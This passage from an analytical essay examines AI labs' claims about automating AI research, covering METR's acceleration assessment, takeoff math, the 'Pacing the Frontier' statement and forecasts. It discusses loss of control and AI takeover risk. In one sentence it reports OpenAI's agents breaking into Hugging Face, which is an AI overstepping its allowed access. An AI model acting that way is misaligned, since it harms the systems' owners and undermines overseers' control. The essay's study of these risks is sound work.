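Anthropic then describes three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls because scaling stops producing gains or chips and energy run short, while today's AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since it has not yet seen the trend slow. In another, AI does most of the development work, but people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the evidence suggests that things are likely heading this way. The third is full RSI, in which the pace depends on available computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms, and people mainly oversee and verify. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or today's rare failures might compound from one generation of models to the next until people lose control.

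This is a little more reserved than Clark's newsletter a month earlier. The company calls full RSI "plausible", while Clark, who co-wrote the piece, had put the probability at 60% or more by the end of 2028. Both can be true if the second future is a stage on the way to the third.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing AI development. It expects that it would slow or temporarily pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody has yet built the systems needed to verify a slowdown or pause. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Governments and companies would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic plans to help work on these problems, but argues that one lab stopping alone would mostly change who leads.

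The offer is a prediction about Anthropic's own conduct, and it commits the company to little until verification exists. Fortune reported that in February 2026, a few months before the offer, Anthropic dropped a firmer promise, its main one, to train no model until it could be sure that its safeguards were good enough. However, City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Amodei and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. The article also quotes Coxon, a former employee, as saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first".

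Amodei has also asked for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that outside testers check powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the deployment of a dangerous model. Blocking deployment might not be enough for automated research, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

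### Hassabis on closing the loop

At Davos, Hassabis was more cautious than Amodei, though he agreed about the direction. He acknowledged that DeepMind is working on self-improvement too, referring in the World Economic Forum's transcript to "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on". He said it "remains to be seen" whether the loop can close without a human in it. He could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics, where a system can check its answers quickly. In messier fields, he thought closing the loop might take AGI itself. He also thought AI still could not come up with a good question or hypothesis, which he considered much harder than solving an existing problem.

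The two men's forecasts differ partly because they are forecasting different things. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, but he requires AGI to have all of a person's cognitive abilities, and he includes robotics. Experiments and hardware would slow progress toward that goal however quickly the software improved. AI research is mostly code and mathematics, so by his own test AI can automate much of it. The rest, deciding which experiments should get computing power, has slow and uncertain feedback, the same problem he sees in the natural sciences.

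Hassabis also talked in Davos about models that "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. The Axios article *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* treats this as RSI, but a model that keeps learning is not necessarily building a successor. In the panel discussion, Hassabis listed continual learning among the ideas researchers would need if self-improvement "doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own".

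By May 2026 Hassabis sounded more urgent. He ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor that by "singularity" he meant the era we are in. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he admitted to using some slightly provocative terms because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. About RSI he said, "All the leading labs are quite focused on that", and he expected it to clearly speed up research but also bring risks. So far he saw "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers much more productive. A year earlier, Altman had called much the same thing "larval", which, unlike "soft", implies that it will grow into something more.

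DeepMind already had a small working example of an AI system improving the training of the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic score, so it suits this kind of problem but is much less useful for choosing a research direction.

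DeepMind made stronger statements in November 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become its head in August, described RSI as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses RSI to mean AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is close to what Hassabis had called "soft". *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the same interview, reports that Kavukcuoglu also said Google would not remove human oversight entirely.

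### How the three companies' statements differ

OpenAI's public target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Clark's forecast runs to the end of 2028, but it is for a more demanding system, since OpenAI's researcher would still work under human supervision. If neither system appears by its date, OpenAI will have missed its target, but Clark's forecast will not have been refuted. DeepMind appears to have no public deadline for automating research. The dates Hassabis gave, around 2030 and possibly 2029 when he spoke in May, are for AGI.

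Anthropic's leaders speak of automated AI research as a forecast, but the company treats it more like an aim than that suggests. The subtitle of *When AI builds itself* begins "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement" (RSI), and Anthropic describes handing a growing share of its development work to Claude. Clark's description of DeepMind as the most circumspect of the three companies was fair in May, but Kavukcuoglu now credits RSI with progress that DeepMind has already made. The three companies differ more in what they have promised than in what they are doing. OpenAI plans its work around its dates, while Amodei's and Clark's dates are predictions that could prove wrong without Anthropic missing a goal it had set.

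## What the statements show about the speed of takeoff

To get from a leader's statement about automating AI research to a fast takeoff, a reader has to accept five claims:

1. The leaders mean what they say.
2. Money and effort follow.
3. The effort succeeds roughly on time.
4. Success speeds up AI progress as a whole.
5. The gains feed back strongly enough to keep progress accelerating.

Suppose someone gives each claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true. All five then have a 33% chance of being true together. If the leaders' statements removed every doubt about their sincerity and their spending, the figure would rise to 51%, and the remaining doubts would be about things that a leader's intentions can't settle. (These aren't the odds of a fast takeoff, which could also start at a company whose leaders never announced anything.)

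### Sincerity, money and marketing

Clark based part of his argument in *Automating AI Research*, the newsletter issue with his 60% forecast, on what the companies announce. He wrote that the industry "is literally saying" that automating AI research is its goal. Besides OpenAI's intern target, he pointed to Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers and to DeepMind's position that alignment research should be automated "when feasible". He also cited two startups, Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million to automate AI research, and Mirendil, which wants to build systems that excel at it. Clark thought people should surely expect at least some progress, because companies that share this goal have hundreds of billions of dollars behind them.

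The argument supports the modest conclusion of "some progress." The hundreds of billions of spending are harder to interpret, because the money also buys chips that serve ordinary customers. The startups are easier to interpret, because they have little else to sell if the automation fails, but $500 million is tiny next to OpenAI's infrastructure commitments.

These statements could be marketing, since a company raising money gains if investors believe that its product will soon improve itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic recently went public. This incentive is a good reason to discount the companies' dates and predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt that they use AI heavily in their own research. Toner and colleagues held a closed workshop in July 2025 with company researchers, officials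 and academics, and concluded from private conversations that this use is "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models.

Hype can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic has at least once played down how much AI speeds it up. Its public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a large speed-up but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. But a doubling is also the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to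 report a low number. A few months later, in the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, which discourages false claims, but lawyers also tend to include even unlikely risks.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people discounted the insiders too much. When outside evaluators confirmed in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up, he asked in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) why anyone was surprised, since people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" about it. He has a point about the direction of the change. But taking insiders at their word would also have meant accepting Amodei's guess about software engineers, which looks too strong. Their statements are therefore a better guide to what they are seeing now than to when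 future advances will come.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow development alone.

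*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list from launch day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the number as 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Clark also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher now at Safe Superintelligence. Altman and Hassabis probably hadn't signed, since Nolan and Willison were both picking out the best-known signatories and neither names them. Altman did make a similar point on a podcast after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

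A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight, because people seldom make damaging admissions they don't believe. This statement is partly against its signatories' interest. They told a government that their employers might build systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, a warning that invites regulation. The anonymous signatories also got no publicity for signing.

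But signing didn't require anyone to give anything up, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would leave today's leaders in the lead. Supporting a slowdown became even easier for companies in September, when their government ruled one out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

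The statement is also fairly good evidence that senior people at rival companies take automated AI research seriously, but poor evidence of how soon they expect it. In its policy report *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress criticizes "pacing" as a vague term that could cover many different measures. It also splits the statement into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. Someone who gives full automation in the next few years only a 10% chance could still sign, because having no tools ready would be reckless. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed in Nolan's article that for many signatories it was "just a general sense of uneasiness".

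### Is the work arriving on time?

OpenAI has met one deadline, by its own measurements. Outsiders can check progress separately using METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Clark puts it at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Newsroom America reports that it doubles every four months.

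Toner and colleagues think a high degree of automation will probably require AI that can reliably complete tasks lasting several months. Three months of work is about 500 hours, a little over five doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach that length in late 2027, shortly before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The target is therefore not unreasonable on this measure, but the calculation has two weaknesses. It requires AI to succeed only half the time, which is not reliable, and most of METR's older tasks had answers that a program could check.

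METR's latest tests include tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction is much more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, so the results suggest that the time horizon overstates how close models are to doing all of a researcher's work.

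### How much faster is research?

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 study, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average (METR 2026). An error that large could mean believing that AI saved 20% of the time when it had added 20%. In a later survey, published in METR (2026), METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. In May 2026, METR criticized the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

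Controlled experiments, by contrast, now probably underestimate the speedup from AI. When METR repeated its developer study, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most, so in February 2026 METR called its new estimate a probable lower bound. The second study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which may have deterred some participants.

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa asked what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies about research. He started from the amount of code to try to avoid self-reports. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, total output rose by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of 8) under one standard economic model. Every model in the note gives a factor above 2.

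Under a strict bottleneck, each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. By Amdahl's law, a researcher's output could then at most double, even if writing code took no time. The amount of useful code could also at most double. An eightfold rise in code rules out such a bottleneck, unless much of the extra code is of little use. This is plausible, because a team may use the extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

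The most direct outside evidence came in November 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes the findings:

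| Finding | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks |
| Progress has sped up on well-defined tasks | 1.4 times if the comparison includes other labs' models |
| Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it | METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems |
| AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | A tentative estimate, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 |

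This is much better evidence than a staff survey because it measures the models themselves. It isn't fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

It is hard to separate AI's contribution from everything else. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but it linked this to reasoning models, which jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. A new training method can speed up a whole field even if people invented it without AI. METR's 80% estimate is a judgment about how much of the recent change has a different cause, and outsiders can't check it while the evidence is secret.

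Taken at face value, the assessment supports the claim that automation already speeds up AI progress as a whole, at one company and on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who did not work on the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

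### When acceleration keeps going

If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, two years bring as much progress as four used to, which is not a runaway process. Cotra writes in the subtitle that the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Whether it compounds depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

The simplest case is a company with a fixed number of chips where AI does all the research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy improvements come first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Suppose the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months:

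| Effect of each doubling of effort | Months for successive doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software 3 times as efficient | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Accelerates |
| Software 2 times as efficient | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Holds steady |
| Software 1.5 times as efficient | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 | Slows down |

Each doubling needs twice as much work as the last. If the software becomes three times as efficient, there are three times as many AI researchers to do that work, so the next doubling takes two thirds as long. If the software becomes only 1.5 times as efficient, the next doubling takes a third longer. Toner and colleagues call the first outcome an "explosion" and the second a "fizzle". In a fizzle, AI research becomes more and more automated, but its results are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early.

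Real companies differ from this simple case in ways that could make progress faster or slower. They keep buying chips, which can sustain fast progress even when the feedback is too weak to do so alone. But they also need chips to run experiments, so a million more AI researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips.

None of the leaders' dates shows whether this condition is met, since an automated researcher could arrive in March 2028 in any row of the table. Willison mentions that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, which lets the same budget run 25% more AI. This is a real feedback effect, but individual gains don't show that the condition is met either, because acceleration requires gains like this to keep coming at a rising rate. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is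 the most relevant outside judgment so far, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, a decision Mowshowitz regretted.

### Forecasters and skeptics

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

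The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of METR's numbers. METR estimates that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, and the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They got a date of mid-to-late 2027 by extending the recent trend in research taste, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does, and mid-2028 by extending staff's estimates of their own speed-up. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

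The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, several of the dates move later together. The group deserves credit for publishing predictions specific enough to be proven wrong, but its record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By their own account, they then underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

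Other people drew different dates from the same news. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a roundup of reactions, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Skeptics expect bottlenecks to slow takeoff, especially in work whose results are hard to check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

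Toner and colleagues illustrate how each side can answer the other's evidence. Skeptics might point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect fast progress answer that the models only lack good software tools and will catch up once they have them. People who expect fast progress also point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and expect each newly automated task to help automate the next. Skeptics answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

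More data may not settle the argument in time. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of progress on the hardest work, such as setting a research strategy, until shortly before full automation. That weakens the skeptics' case from METR's judgment tasks, since a model that scores zero this year could improve quickly, though this isn't evidence that it will. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now, but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

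They also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. Some thought it obvious that AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things too. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, AI research could speed up sharply long before medicine and manufacturing change, and governments would have some time to respond.
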